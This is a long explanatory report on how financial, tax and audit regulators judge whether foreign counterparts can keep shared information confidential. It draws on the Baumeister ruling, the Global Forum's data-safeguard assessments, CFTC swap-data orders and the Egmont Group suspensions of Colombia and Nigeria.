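A German case shows how much can depend on one definition. Ewald Baumeister lost money in Phoenix, an investment firm that ran a Ponzi scheme and became insolvent in 2005. He asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, for its files on the firm, including audit reports, internal papers and correspondence. BaFin refused. Germany's records law exempts information that a statute requires officials to keep secret, so the dispute was about how much of the file the secrecy duty covered.

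The German courts disagreed. In 2008 a Frankfurt court ordered BaFin to release the documents, apart from trade secrets and papers relating to the British supervisor of the time. In 2013 an appeal court took a narrower view of secrecy, holding that BaFin could withhold only trade secrets and other people's personal data, and had to identify each item. On that view, a British supervisor's frank opinion of Phoenix would apparently have been protected only where it contained such secrets or data.

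Germany's highest administrative court then asked the EU's top court what EU law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Baumeister* (2018) rejected the idea that everything in a supervisor's file is automatically confidential. Information is confidential if it meets two conditions:

- It is not public.
- Its disclosure would be likely to harm the person who provided it, a third party, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system.

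Harm to the supervisory system is a much wider ground than trade secrecy. It could cover a foreign supervisor's opinion of a firm, if releasing it would make supervisors less willing to write to each other. But BaFin would have to justify this for the specific information. BaFin's *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG*, an internal instruction that followed the ruling, normally requires staff to decide document by document.

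Confidentiality can also expire. The Court held that an authority must judge whether information is confidential when someone requests it, not when the authority received it. Business secrets normally lose their protection after five years, unless their owner shows that they are still essential to its commercial position. This rule does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods and strategy. A sender should therefore ask how long the counterpart will keep a file, because the information in it may lose protection during that time.

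The ruling interpreted a 2004 directive on investment firms. The EBA's list is based on a different directive, on banking, which also imposes a duty of professional secrecy. The ruling left EU countries free to protect a supervisor's whole file or to release the parts that are not confidential, so a foreign regulator vetting European counterparts would have to read each country's law separately. *Towards a Single Standard* (2018), a reform proposal, called for one directly applicable EU regulation on professional secrecy to replace the various existing provisions.

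A sender can reduce this uncertainty when it sends the file. Under the 2004 directive, an EU authority sending a document to another could bar the recipient from disclosing it without the sender's express agreement. The Court treated this as stricter protection that applied regardless of its own two conditions. A regulator outside the EU could ask for a similar clause in its own agreement, but would need to check that the counterpart's courts would respect it.

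### What courts can demand

The EU's own secrecy rules have exceptions. They allow disclosure in criminal cases, and some information about a bankrupt investment firm may be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings. An earlier ruling, quoted by EU Law Radar, limits disclosure about bankrupt firms to information that does not concern third parties and that the proceedings require. In September 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) announced that supervisors may also have to disclose secret information to protect someone's right to defend themselves. Agence Europe's *National authorities must weigh up interests related to preserving professional secrecy* reported that authorities and courts must weigh that person's interest in access against the interest in secrecy.

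An assessor using EU law as the standard can't fail a foreign regime just because a criminal court could order the regulator to hand over a file. The assessment depends on how wide the court's power is, whether the regulator can object, and whether the judge can keep the document out of the public record. These rules are often in procedural codes rather than banking law. For the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the European Banking Authority cites the federal court rules on discovery and subpoenas, and for Japan's supervisors it cites the codes of civil and criminal procedure.

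### The objection that texts ignore practice

The main objection to the EBA's method is that regulators can't tell from a statute whether anyone obeys it. The EBA does look at practice when it helps the EU decide whether a country's banking rules are equivalent to its own, which affects how much capital European banks must hold against their business there. For that decision, the EBA's *Bilateral cooperation and equivalence* describes two questionnaires, followed by monitoring that includes the country's enforcement practices. It describes no such monitoring for secrecy rules.

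The method is cheap because lawyers and translators can do most of the work without visiting the counterpart, and dozens of authorities can use the result. The findings are also easy to compare, because the EBA asks the same questions of every regime. Outsiders can challenge the findings too. For example, a Serbian lawyer can look up the articles that the EBA cites and point out that one no longer exists. In 2025 the EBA removed three articles of Serbia's banking law from the country's entry because other provisions had replaced them. The British veterinary agency's commitment to FDA contains no such citations for outsiders to check.

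However, the EBA makes its findings harder to challenge than they need to be. Every entry on the list reads "Equivalent", so readers can't see which regimes failed or how serious a gap must be for a regime to fail. The EBA also held no public consultation in 2022 or 2025, on the ground that the guidelines do not directly affect financial institutions. A bank could reasonably disagree, because its loan files might be sent abroad.

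Reading the law is most useful for finding reasons not to share. If the sending regulator finds no gaps, it can easily learn a little more by asking for the evidence of past enforcement that the EBA's principles mention. It could also ask which requests for records the counterpart has refused and whether the courts upheld those refusals.

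## How to test whether a counterpart's security works

Secrecy laws do little to stop hackers or careless employees, so a regulator also has to look at how the counterpart runs its computers and manages its staff. The most detailed public procedure for this comes from taxation. The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an international body that works through the OECD, assesses how well each country's tax authority protects data before other countries send it details of bank accounts.

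Under this system, banks tell their own tax authority each year about accounts that foreign residents hold, and that authority passes the data to the account holders' home countries. The exchange now covers 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to Regfollower's summary of the Global Forum's 2025 annual report.

The Global Forum does not assess bank supervisors or securities regulators, and a tax authority's result reveals little about the country's central bank, which has its own staff, servers and secrecy law. A financial regulator can still use the Forum's questions, because few of them concern tax. Both kinds of authority hold records of people's financial affairs and must guard against hackers and bribed employees. The OECD's *Documents available to tax authorities upon request* lists a confidentiality self-assessment tool for non-tax authorities.

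A financial regulator would need to adapt the questions used for tax data to the way it exchanges information. Tax data arrives once a year in a standard electronic format, while bank supervisors also exchange opinions by email and in meetings. A supervisor would therefore want to know more about how the counterpart protects mailboxes and meeting notes.

### What the Global Forum requires

The OECD's *Terms of Reference for the Confidentiality and Data Safeguards Assessment* sets out three core requirements, on law, security management and enforcement, divided into nine sub-requirements. The accompanying questionnaire is available only to authorised officials who ask for it, according to the OECD's *Confidentiality and Information Security Management Toolkit* (2020). The evidence in the last column below is therefore illustrative.

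| Sub-requirement | What the Global Forum expects | Evidence an assessor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Law: legal framework | Domestic law protects taxpayer information, including data from abroad, and allows access, disclosure and use only in specific and limited circumstances that fit the treaty | The statute, with a note on how it applies to foreign data |
| Security: overall management | A written policy that senior managers own, a systematic way of managing risks, and plans for keeping services running | A risk register with recent entries and a named person responsible for each |
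| Security: staff | Background checks on candidates, employees and contractors, regular training, and procedures for people who leave or change jobs | Completed checks for a sample of staff and contractors |
| Security: premises | Secure perimeters and entry controls for employees, visitors and contractors | A site security plan and the visitor log |
| Security: IT systems | Protection for computers, servers and software, and access only for people who need it | A list of every account that can open foreign data, with the reason |
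| Security: information handling | Rules for naming, classifying, sharing, storing and destroying files | A labelled file, and a record showing that staff destroyed an old one on time |
| Security: monitoring and audit | Logs and alerts that can detect improper access, a way of finding and fixing weaknesses, incident management, and audits | An audit report, and proof that managers fixed what the auditor found |
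| Enforcement: penalties | Significant penalties for improper access, disclosure or use | The penalty provisions and past disciplinary decisions |
| Enforcement: response to breaches | Investigation, remedies, and notice to the other countries' authorities | The report on a past incident, or on a rehearsal if there has been none |

The Global Forum's legal requirement resembles the EBA's principles for bank supervisors, but the EBA's method has no equivalent of the Forum's six sub-requirements on security. The Forum also requires penalties, which the EBA only records.

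Before the assessment starts, each country has to describe what happens to foreign data from the day it arrives until someone destroys it. The assessors use this description to decide which offices and systems to examine. Suppose Singapore sends Uganda's tax authority the balance of a Ugandan resident's account. An official downloads the data, and a computer matches it to the resident's tax return. An auditor copies the balance into a case file, and the backup system makes another copy overnight. If a private company runs the database, its engineers may be able to read the balance too. An assessor who looked only at the office where the data arrived would miss most of the places it could leak from.

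Staff must also be able to tell that the data came from abroad under a treaty. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a bank balance in a case file might treat it as domestic information and pass it to another government department, which the treaty might forbid. A bank supervisor has the same problem when someone pastes a foreign colleague's opinion into an internal memo without naming the source.

The OECD applies two principles to computer system access. "Need to know" means an official may see only the data a task requires. "Least privileged access" means an account has only the powers its user needs, so someone who only needs to read records can't export or delete them. Together, the principles limit what a thief can do with a stolen password.

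### ISO 27000 as a yardstick

The Global Forum measures security against the ISO/IEC 27000 series, standards published jointly by the International Organisation for Standardisation and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The series describes good practice in managing information security, including how to assess risks and choose controls. A tax authority must show that its framework is consistent with the series or an equivalent standard, or is itself equivalent.

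The terms of reference do not require an ISO certificate, so a country can keep its national standard. Assessors then have to judge whether its different controls protect data equally well. If a counterpart offers a certificate as proof, the sender should check that it covers the systems that would hold the sender's files.

The Global Forum sets some minimum controls for every authority and expects the rest to match each authority's systems and risks. An authority that kept foreign data on one isolated computer would need fewer controls than one that let thousands of auditors search the data from their desks.

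Written policies are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are weak evidence. The OECD offers tax authorities templates for a risk register and for policies on acceptable use, remote access, personal devices and managing software weaknesses. The templates save a small authority a lot of drafting, but an authority could also use them to produce a respectable set of policies in a week without changing how anyone works. Records of the policies in use are much harder to produce on demand. For a remote access policy, an assessor could ask for last month's log of remote connections and pick out one from an unusual place or hour. If nobody at the authority can explain the connection, the policy probably has little effect.

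### Three rounds of assessment

The Global Forum began pre-exchange assessments in 2015. Because these take place before a country receives any data, assessors can examine how the authority protects its own taxpayers' information and plans to use foreign data, but not how it handles foreign data in practice. Post-exchange assessments, which began in 2019, cover the security of foreign data once the authority has received it and is using it. Assessors could then compare the list of people allowed to open the data with the log of those who did.

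A third round is now under way, which each country enters after completing its post-exchange assessment. The OECD links the new round to rapid change in technology and cybersecurity. An authority that encrypted its files well in 2017 might now be using outdated software. A single certification with no renewal date, such as FDA's, would not show this.

The assessors are information security experts from the members' administrations, and the Global Forum's secretariat supports them. They know what a working tax authority looks like, which should help them recognise a policy that nobody follows. Like any peer assessors, they may be lenient, but they have a reason to be strict because their own country may have to send data from its banks to the authority they are assessing.

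If assessors find weaknesses before exchange begins, the country must make improvements before it can pass and receive data. In later rounds, assessors make recommendations, and if the problems are serious, the country may lose its clearance to receive data until they are satisfied that it has fixed them. Switzerland applied this rule to Bulgaria in 2019, when the State Secretariat for International Finance announced that data transfers would resume only after the Global Forum had confirmed that Bulgaria had fixed the problems.

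A pass has larger consequences in tax information exchange than in drug regulation, where FDA still decides each request. About 100 countries committed in 2014 to exchange data with every interested partner that meets the confidentiality standard, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025). If assessors wrongly pass one authority, dozens of countries may send it data, although each can suspend exchanges if it learns that the authority is not complying.

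The terms of reference don't specify whether assessors must visit the authority or may work from documents and interviews, so a financial regulator that copied the method would have to decide. It could review documents first and save visits for counterparts that would receive large or especially sensitive files.

Other groups of tax officials can reuse the results. As of October 2024, the OECD named only one, the Inclusive Framework on BEPS, a group of countries that works against tax avoidance by multinational companies. One of its standards covers reports in which the largest companies list their income and taxes country by country. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), which covers 142 countries and territories, includes a check on the confidentiality and proper use of those reports. Reuse saves an authority from answering the same questions twice, but it works only if the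 new information passes through the systems already assessed. The OECD therefore asks countries to report any differences in how they handle it.

### How many countries have fallen short

The number of countries assessed has to be estimated. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025) reported that 116 countries and territories had begun automatic exchange by December 2025, and each should have had an assessment first. Regfollower's summary gives 118, but that figure refers to reviews of the laws that make banks report accounts.

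The Global Forum does not appear to publish how many countries failed or lost their clearance. The best substitute comes from Switzerland, which has announced how many partners it sent nothing to because they did not meet the international requirements on confidentiality and data security.

Switzerland excluded Cyprus and Romania in 2018, its first year of exchanges, according to Fortune (2018). In 2019, it received data from 75 countries but withheld its own from eight of them on these grounds. Swissinfo's *Switzerland shares details of 3.1 million bank accounts held by foreigners* lists the eight as Belize, Bulgaria, Costa Rica, Curaçao, Cyprus, Montserrat, Romania, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The number was 14 out of 96 partners in 2021, according to Swissinfo, and 14 out of 101 in 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *Exchange of information with 101 countries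 on around 3.4 million financial accounts*.

About one partner in seven therefore fell short in 2021 and 2022. The standard looks demanding, especially beside the EBA's list, where every entry is marked "Equivalent". Three of the countries held back in 2019 were members of the European Union, so the difficulty wasn't limited to small islands or poor countries. In its announcements, Switzerland didn't specify whether a country's problem was its law, its computers or an unfinished assessment. The announcements are also several years old, and Switzerland had 113 partners by October 2026, according to TicinoNews' *La Svizzera ha scambiato dati finanziari con 113 Stati* (2026).

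The OECD's 2025 update records that Curaçao had temporarily suspended exchanges while it reviewed its confidentiality and data safeguards. Regfollower reported that Singapore then removed Curaçao from the list of places for which its banks must report accounts. In 2026, an Orbitax headline mentioned Switzerland's plans for reciprocal exchange with Curaçao, which suggests that confidence was returning. In November 2025, Curaçao Chronicle's *Ransomware Attack on Curaçao Tax Office Highlights Growing Cyber Risks* (2025) described an attack that had forced the tax office to take a core system offline. The OECD did not mention this attack when it recorded the suspension, and the two may be unrelated.

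Critics have asked the OECD for fuller figures. Filippo Noseda, a partner at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has raised concerns about the exchange system for about ten years. In *Security concerns relating to CRS data transmission*, Noseda (2025) asked how many countries had suffered breaches of exchanged data, and how many had been blocked or suspended from receiving data. He wrote that the OECD had not acknowledged his earlier letters. His request is reasonable, because a count of failures and suspensions would help outsiders judge how strict the assessors are without telling a hacker which authority to attack or how.

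Noseda also questions the security of the Common Transmission System, the channel through which all participating countries send their data. The Global Forum manages this system itself, but its terms of reference for assessments cover tax authorities. A country could therefore pass every sub-requirement and still lose data to interception in transit. Any regulator that copies the method should check the channel separately.

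After a cyberattack on the French tax system, Mishcon de Reya's *Renewed security concerns relating to OECD bulk collection of data (CRS/BO)* (2026) called for a moratorium on the exchanges and an independent security audit. An attack on one large authority is weak evidence that the assessments do no good, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without them. But it does show that even a wealthy country's tax system can be attacked, and the OECD accepts that it cannot rule out breaches entirely.

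Findings are published for a separate Global Forum standard, under which countries answer individual requests for information. A review of Viet Nam found that its procedures for keeping foreign information confidential needed improvement, according to Regfollower. A sender can use this finding to see roughly where to look, but it doesn't describe the weakness precisely enough for a thief to exploit.

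### A lighter test for audit regulators

US law asks much less of foreign audit regulators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies on American stock markets, and it may share confidential findings about a firm with the foreign authority that oversees the same firm. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the foreign authority must first provide three things:

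- whatever assurances of confidentiality the PCAOB requests
- a description of its information systems and controls
- a description of its country's laws and regulations on access to information.

The PCAOB must also find that sharing is appropriate, and that it is necessary to protect investors or to carry out the law that governs the PCAOB. Congress added these conditions in 2010. When the PCAOB shares the same findings with an American agency, the law requires the agency to keep them confidential. Congress can't easily impose that duty on a foreign authority, which may be why it asked for assurances and descriptions.

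The law requires a counterpart to describe its computer systems to the PCAOB, which FDA's published commitments don't. However, it sets no standard for those systems, such as ISO 27000, and doesn't require the PCAOB to verify the description. The PCAOB can decide whether to demand proof, or to refuse to share information if the description raises concerns.

A counterpart's written description of its security can reveal things that an inspector would probably miss. It should mention any power of courts or parliament to demand the files, and it can cover backup sites, regional offices and contractors that an inspector has no time to visit. Omissions may also show the sender what to ask next, for example if the counterpart describes its own staff in detail but never mentions the company that runs its email. The sender also keeps the description as a record, so if a leak later shows that part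 of it was false, the counterpart can't easily claim a misunderstanding.

An inspection shows whether the counterpart does what it describes. Suppose the counterpart says it closes employees' accounts on the day they leave. An inspector can ask for the names of the last ten people who left and look them up in the list of active accounts. If three accounts still work, officials may have described the policy honestly without knowing that staff didn't always follow it. Inspectors can also ask junior staff whom they would call about a lost laptop. An employee who doesn't know will probably delay the response to a theft by hours, however good the written procedure is.

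The right test depends on how much information will be shared. If the PCAOB is sending a counterpart findings about a single accounting firm, a visit could cost more than the risk justifies. A tax authority that receives account data on thousands of people every year is a much more attractive target, and one breach could expose all of them. A regulator can also combine the two methods with little extra work by asking for a description, choosing three claims from it, and requesting the records behind them. The counterpart should not learn in advance which claims the regulator will choose.

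### The burden on poorer countries

A tax authority with a few dozen computer staff has to meet the same nine sub-requirements as the largest authorities. It needs people who can run risk assessments, monitor logs and respond to incidents, and it must compete with private companies to hire them. If it fails to meet the requirements, its country can still send data abroad but receives none, so the authority gets no information through the system about money its residents hold in foreign banks. The country may need the tax on that money more than richer countries do.

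A leak harms the account holder equally wherever it occurs, and a lower standard for poor countries would give thieves an obvious place to attack. The Global Forum has kept one standard for all countries and given poorer ones more time. Developing countries without a financial centre did not have to begin exchanges by 2018 and may choose their own timetable. Since the original commitments, 27 more countries and territories have set a date, most of them developing countries of this kind.

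The Global Forum also helps authorities prepare. Its secretariat can carry out a pre-assessment, which compares an authority's security with the requirements before the formal assessment begins. According to the OECD, the secretariat then helps the authority write a realistic plan for closing the gaps. In return, the government must make a firm political commitment to explore a timetable for exchange. Authorities that would rather start alone can use the OECD's toolkit, which has more than 90 pages of guidance on the nine sub-requirements. *Guide for the Protection and Ethical use of Information* (Revilak De la Vega, Rodríguez Calderón and colleagues, 2025) also covers how a tax administration can implement the ISO 27000 series.

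Advice is of limited use to an authority without staff to carry it out. In May 2026, the Global Forum started a 15-month course for information security officers in tax authorities, according to the OECD's *Global forum launches Information Security Officer Leadership Programme to strengthen data security* (2026). Participants practise the job's tasks, such as choosing and monitoring security controls, though an authority could still lose a newly trained officer to another employer, such as a bank.

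The Global Forum gave direct technical help to more than 110 of its 172 members in 2025 and trained over 20,000 officials, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* (2026). These figures cover every aspect of tax transparency, so they don't show how much of the effort went into security.

Some poorer countries seem able to meet the standard. When Singapore removed Curaçao from its list, it added Rwanda, Senegal and Uganda, so Singaporean banks must now report accounts held by residents of those countries. Since only countries that satisfy the confidentiality requirements may receive data, all three have presumably passed their first assessment.

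The secretariat has a conflict of interest because it both helps countries prepare for the assessment and supports the teams that carry it out. It also wants more countries to take part. Using experts from member countries as assessors reduces the risk that the secretariat will approve its own work, but those experts may still rely on it for background on the country being assessed.

A bank supervisor or drug regulator that finds weaknesses in a poorer counterpart's security could offer similar help instead of refusing to share. It might lend a security specialist for a month, or start by sharing files that would do little harm if they leaked. It should then ask someone who was not involved in the help to decide whether the counterpart is ready for more sensitive files.

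## How to check who controls the counterpart and how it may use the information

A counterpart's own government can disclose confidential information even if the counterpart's computer systems are secure. In 2024, Gustavo Petro, then president of Colombia, publicly revealed documents that Israel had sent in confidence to Colombia's financial intelligence unit, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026). The documents concerned Colombia's purchase of the spyware Pegasus. Petro said, as quoted in The Rage's *Colombia Implicates Financial Intelligence Unit In Pegasus Scandal*, that the unit needed written consent from the Israeli authority to share the material with anyone else. He said he was exempt because he was the president and was not maintaining diplomatic relations with Israel.

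The head of state disclosed the documents, so better encryption would not have helped. Regulators often approach this risk by asking whether a counterpart is "independent", but that word covers several questions: whether ministers or the police can give the authority orders, whether other parts of the state have a legal right to its files, and whether the authority needs the information for its own work. A sender learns more by checking each of these separately, because a central bank that takes orders from nobody may still have to answer a parliamentary committee's questions, and a ministry under a politician's control may have a very good reason to want a file.

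### Who can give the counterpart orders

The clearest published cases involve financial intelligence units, which analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions and pass their findings to investigators. Their files name people who may have done nothing wrong, and a leak can also prompt a money launderer to move the funds.

The Egmont Group, a network of 177 financial intelligence units, requires its members to be free from undue influence by politicians, government or industry. Its chair, Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2024), explained in *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia* that such influence could expose other members to breaches of confidentiality. The group cut Colombia's unit off from its secure network in September 2024, though the unit remained a member. Morales (2026) reported in *Colombia podrá volver a compartir inteligencia financiera con otros países* that the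 unit regained access in October 2026 after completing an action plan.

According to AP's *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*, Petro argued that he had acted in the nation's interests. Many Colombians may have agreed, because the documents concerned how an earlier government had paid for spyware. A sender therefore has to allow for politicians who disclose a file because they sincerely believe the public should see it, as well as for corrupt ones.

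In Nigeria, the worry was about investigators, because the country's financial intelligence unit sat inside the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), which investigates fraud and corruption. The government said the unit ran itself, but the government had not passed a law making it autonomous, according to TheCable's *Buhari’s anti-graft war suffers massive setback*.

The heads of the Egmont Group's other financial intelligence units suspended Nigeria's unit by consensus in July 2017. The group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2017) cites repeated failures to address concerns about protecting confidential information, including information from abroad. It also cites doubts about the legal basis and clarity of the unit's independence from Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC). TheCable reported that the group was also worried about constant leaks to the Nigerian media.

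Concerns about who controls a unit and how it uses information are probably connected. Units exchange information as intelligence, and the sender usually restricts its use. An investigator who wants to win a case has reasons to show a judge a foreign report or brief a journalist about it. If the investigator's boss also runs the unit, its staff will find it hard to refuse the investigator's requests.

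Nairametrics (2018) reported that the Egmont Group wanted the unit to be independent from the EFCC, have a proper legal framework and move to separate premises. Nigeria then passed a law for the unit. Realnews' *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018) quotes a speaker involved in passing the law, who said that a fact-finding mission made an unscheduled visit to the unit's Abuja office and inspected all its facilities. The group lifted the suspension that same month, September 2018.

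An unannounced visit was a sensible check, because a new statute can't show whether EFCC staff still have access to the unit's files. But the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2018) credits only the legislative changes. It doesn't mention the visit or say whether the leaks had stopped.

A unit can be part of a larger agency and still qualify. At the meeting that suspended Nigeria, the group endorsed Germany's unit, which had just moved under the authority of the German customs service. The group did not explain why it treated the two differently, but presumably only German law made the unit's separation from its parent agency clear enough.

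El Salvador's suspension in 2018 is harder to explain by concerns about secrecy. The Egmont Group suspended the country's financial intelligence unit because it could not be sure the unit was operationally independent. The group cited no leak, and it acknowledged that the unit was trying to fix the problem through new legislation. It also called independence essential to a unit's effectiveness against corruption. A unit that takes orders from ministers may avoid investigating them. That is a good reason to require independence, but it is weak evidence about whether the unit can keep a foreign file confidential.

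According to TheCable, the group wanted Nigeria's unit to be autonomous in its funding, its operations and its management of intelligence. A drug or bank regulator could ask a counterpart about the same matters:

- Who can dismiss the head of the authority, and on what grounds?
- Who approves its budget?
- Can a minister direct it in an individual case?
- Does anyone outside the authority have an account on the system that would hold the sender's files?

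The answer about accounts is the easiest to verify, because the sender can ask for the list. The answer about ministers needs more care, because a law may forbid ministers to give orders but still let them replace an official who disappoints them.

### Whether the counterpart needs the information

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has a formal procedure for checking whether a foreign regulator needs data on swaps. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as fixed interest payments for ones that vary with market rates. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies called swap data repositories hold records of these trades. A competitor could profit from seeing a trader's positions, but foreign regulators have a legitimate interest in them because a bank they supervise may have made risky trades with American partners.

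A foreign regulator used to qualify automatically for access to swap data if it already had an information-sharing agreement with the CFTC. The CFTC's *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) ended this. A foreign authority must now apply for a determination order, a formal finding that it is an appropriate recipient. The companies that run the swap data repositories supported the change, arguing that such agreements could be imprecisely worded and did not show that a regulator was suitable.

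Before issuing an order, the CFTC must be satisfied that the applicant is acting within the scope of its jurisdiction. The CFTC expects the applicant to explain why it needs swap data to do its job. A central bank, for example, could say that it supervises certain banks and needs to know how much they might lose on swaps. A trade ministry that only wanted to learn more about foreign investors would struggle to explain why its job requires the data.

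The CFTC must also find that the applicant has safeguards to keep the data confidential. It looks at how well the applicant's systems would resist intruders, which staff could see the data, and whether the applicant would store it apart from other information. These checks are closer to a tax assessor's list than to FDA's published commitments, although the CFTC decides from an application and the rule doesn't require a visit.

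Meeting both requirements may not be enough. The CFTC also considers how well the applicant has cooperated in the past and whether it gives the CFTC access to trading records in the applicant's country. The CFTC can attach conditions to an order, and can suspend or revoke it. An order can also have an expiry date, which FDA's certifications don't have.

This procedure is unusual because a computer can enforce the finding about need. The applicant has to describe its jurisdiction in a form that a repository can turn into a filter, typically a list of the identification codes of the companies it regulates. If a central bank supervises 40 banks, the repository releases only the trades that include one of those banks' codes, so the central bank can't see the positions of an American hedge fund that never traded with any of them.

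The repositories objected that an early draft of the rule seemed to require them to judge the limits of each foreign regulator's jurisdiction. They said they had neither the information nor the role to do so. The CFTC agreed that they should not have to do legal analysis. It reviews the description of each regulator's jurisdiction, and the repository only has to apply it.

The filter depends on accurate records, but the CFTC acknowledged that some codes are blank, wrong or masked to comply with foreign privacy laws. Repositories must also record what each authority requests, so the CFTC could find out if a regulator ran hundreds of searches on one company just before it was taken over. A sender that emails a file has no comparable way to see what the recipient does with it.

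### What the model arrangement requires

A determination order doesn't open the repositories by itself. The authority must also sign a confidentiality arrangement with the CFTC, normally using the model in Appendix B of the rule. In the CFTC's text as of January 2025, the authority promises to:

- keep the data separate from other information as far as practicable, and give access only to staff who need it for their work
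- stop staff from using the data for any improper purpose, including personal trading and any commercial or business purpose
- publish only aggregated figures that nobody could trace to a particular trader
- pass the data to no one else, except in connection with a legal proceeding to which the authority is a party
- monitor its own compliance, and promptly report any violation to the CFTC and the repositories
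- destroy data that it no longer needs or that falls outside its jurisdiction, and certify this if the CFTC asks.

The EBA checks whether foreign law limits how the counterpart may use information and pass it on. The CFTC writes those limits into its arrangement with the counterpart, so they apply even if the foreign law is vague. The arrangement's promise to report violations is also clearer than anything in the British veterinary agency's commitment to FDA.

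A weakness of the ban on improper use is that it gives private gain as an example but doesn't list the permitted purposes. Suppose a finance ministry supervises banks and also manages the government's shares in one of them. The ban on commercial use should stop the officials who manage the shares from using data on a rival bank's trades, but the same minister may receive briefings from both those officials and the bank supervisors. The CFTC could address this in the order, for example by requiring the ministry to name the office that will hold the data.

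The CFTC does not appear to have published a determination order for any foreign regulator, although its *Appendix B to Part 49* was still in the regulations in September 2026. There is therefore apparently no public record of how the CFTC applies its test or how often regulators fail it. Foreign regulators have other ways to get the data. They need no order for trades reported under their own country's rules to a repository they also supervise. US law also lets the CFTC share information from its own files when a foreign authority asks.

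### The dispute over indemnities

For several years, the Dodd-Frank Act required any authority that wanted a repository's data, including a foreign regulator, to agree to keep the data confidential and to indemnify the repository and the CFTC. This meant covering their expenses in any lawsuit over the information. If a repository had sent a hedge fund's trades to Brazil's central bank, and the fund had sued the repository after a leak, the central bank would have had to pay the repository's legal costs, however large.

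Commenters told the CFTC that the laws of some countries prohibited regulators from making such promises. An open-ended promise could commit public money that no legislature had approved. American agencies faced the same demand, and some also had legal difficulties with it.

The CFTC could not cancel a requirement that Congress had written, so it tried to narrow the requirement's scope. In October 2012, it stated in *Swap Data Repositories* (2012) that the requirement should not prevent foreign regulators from seeing data in which they had an interest of their own. This exemption covered only trades that firms had reported under the foreign regulator's rules, to a repository that the regulator had registered or recognised. It did not cover trades reported only under American rules, which the regulator was least likely to know about.

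Congress repealed the indemnity requirement in December 2015 but kept the requirement for a written promise of confidentiality. By June 2018, nearly eight years after the Dodd-Frank Act, no authority had signed a confidentiality or indemnity agreement under these provisions. The CFTC's regulations still required an indemnity until the new rule took effect that August, so the lack of agreements doesn't show that regulators also disliked the promise of confidentiality.

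This indemnity covered the repositories and the CFTC, but not the traders whose records might leak. It also failed to distinguish careful regulators from careless ones, because neither could sign it. An indemnity would still give a counterpart a financial reason to prevent leaks, and a court might enforce it, whereas FDA's commitments create no legal rights.

### Which other parts of the state can demand the files

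An authority that needs the data and takes no orders from ministers may still be legally required to disclose it. Under the CFTC's model, an authority that receives a legally enforceable demand must notify the CFTC in writing before it complies, claim every appropriate exemption and use its best efforts to protect the information. Advance notice gives the sender time to object, or to ask the counterpart to seek a closed hearing. FDA's partners promise only "prompt" notice, which could arrive after they have disclosed the information.

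A counterpart can keep this promise only if its own law allows it to warn the sender. The published documents for four systems leave different gaps:

| System | Who might demand a file | What the documents establish | What a sender still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Courts and Congress | FDA has promised Japan prompt notice, and steps to keep the material from the public | What a congressional committee may do with a file once it has one |
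| United Kingdom | Courts and Parliament | The veterinary agency has made FDA a similar promise | Whether a minister can see a file without making a formal demand |
| European Union | Courts and parliamentary inquiries | The medicines agency will warn FDA only if this does not harm the proceedings, and will first ask permission | How often a court or parliament refuses permission |
| China | Courts, criminal investigators and tax officials, judging by the laws that the EBA cites | The EBA considers the banking regulator's secrecy regime equivalent to the EU's | Whether the intelligence services can require a file, and whether the regulator may refuse or warn the sender |

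A sender should ask every counterpart, not only China's, which bodies, including intelligence services, can demand a file, whether a judge has to approve, and whether the authority may object. The United States, Britain and EU countries also have intelligence services, and FDA's published promises mention only judicial and legislative demands. A sender that asked only China about intelligence services would be relying on its own assumptions to compare the four governments.

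The CFTC's model gives American recipients more freedom to disclose data than foreign ones. A foreign authority may disclose data only in connection with a proceeding to which it is a party. A federal agency may also disclose data in a case to which the CFTC or the United States is a party, which includes every federal prosecution. A foreign regulator could reasonably ask the CFTC for the same latitude, or ask why American agencies need more.

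The risk also extends beyond formal powers. Petro relied on his office to publish the Israeli documents and did not claim that a statute entitled him to do so. A sender can therefore ask a counterpart for an example of when it refused a senior politician's request. If the counterpart can't think of one, it may never have received such a request, or it may never have refused one.

### Does independence keep secrets?

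Colombia and Nigeria are the best evidence that a counterpart's independence affects whether it keeps information confidential. In Colombia, the president released the file. In Nigeria, a unit whose independence from investigators was unclear had repeatedly failed to address concerns about confidentiality. But the Egmont Group suspends units with serious failures, so we can't tell from its cases how many units under a ministry or police force keep information confidential. Nobody appears to have compared how often independent authorities and ministries leak.

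The CFTC's rule, by contrast, allows ministries of foreign governments to apply for a determination order, and independence is not one of the two required findings. Ministries are also eligible under the SEC's parallel rule for a related class of swaps. Both regulators will therefore consider sending trading records to an office run by a politician, if the office will protect them.

This seems right for leaks. Ministries handle military and diplomatic secrets every day, and many have stricter security than a small regulator could afford. An independent agency can still employ someone who takes a bribe or loses a laptop. Independence may even make a leak harder to discover if it prevents outside auditors from examining the agency's systems.

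A counterpart's independence matters more for preventing misuse than for preventing leaks. In an undated statement, the Egmont Group responded to allegations that some financial intelligence units had used their powers to restrict or coerce civil society groups that criticised the government. A unit could use foreign intelligence this way without making any of it public, and the sender might never find out. Security inspectors would find nothing wrong, because everyone reading the files would have permission.

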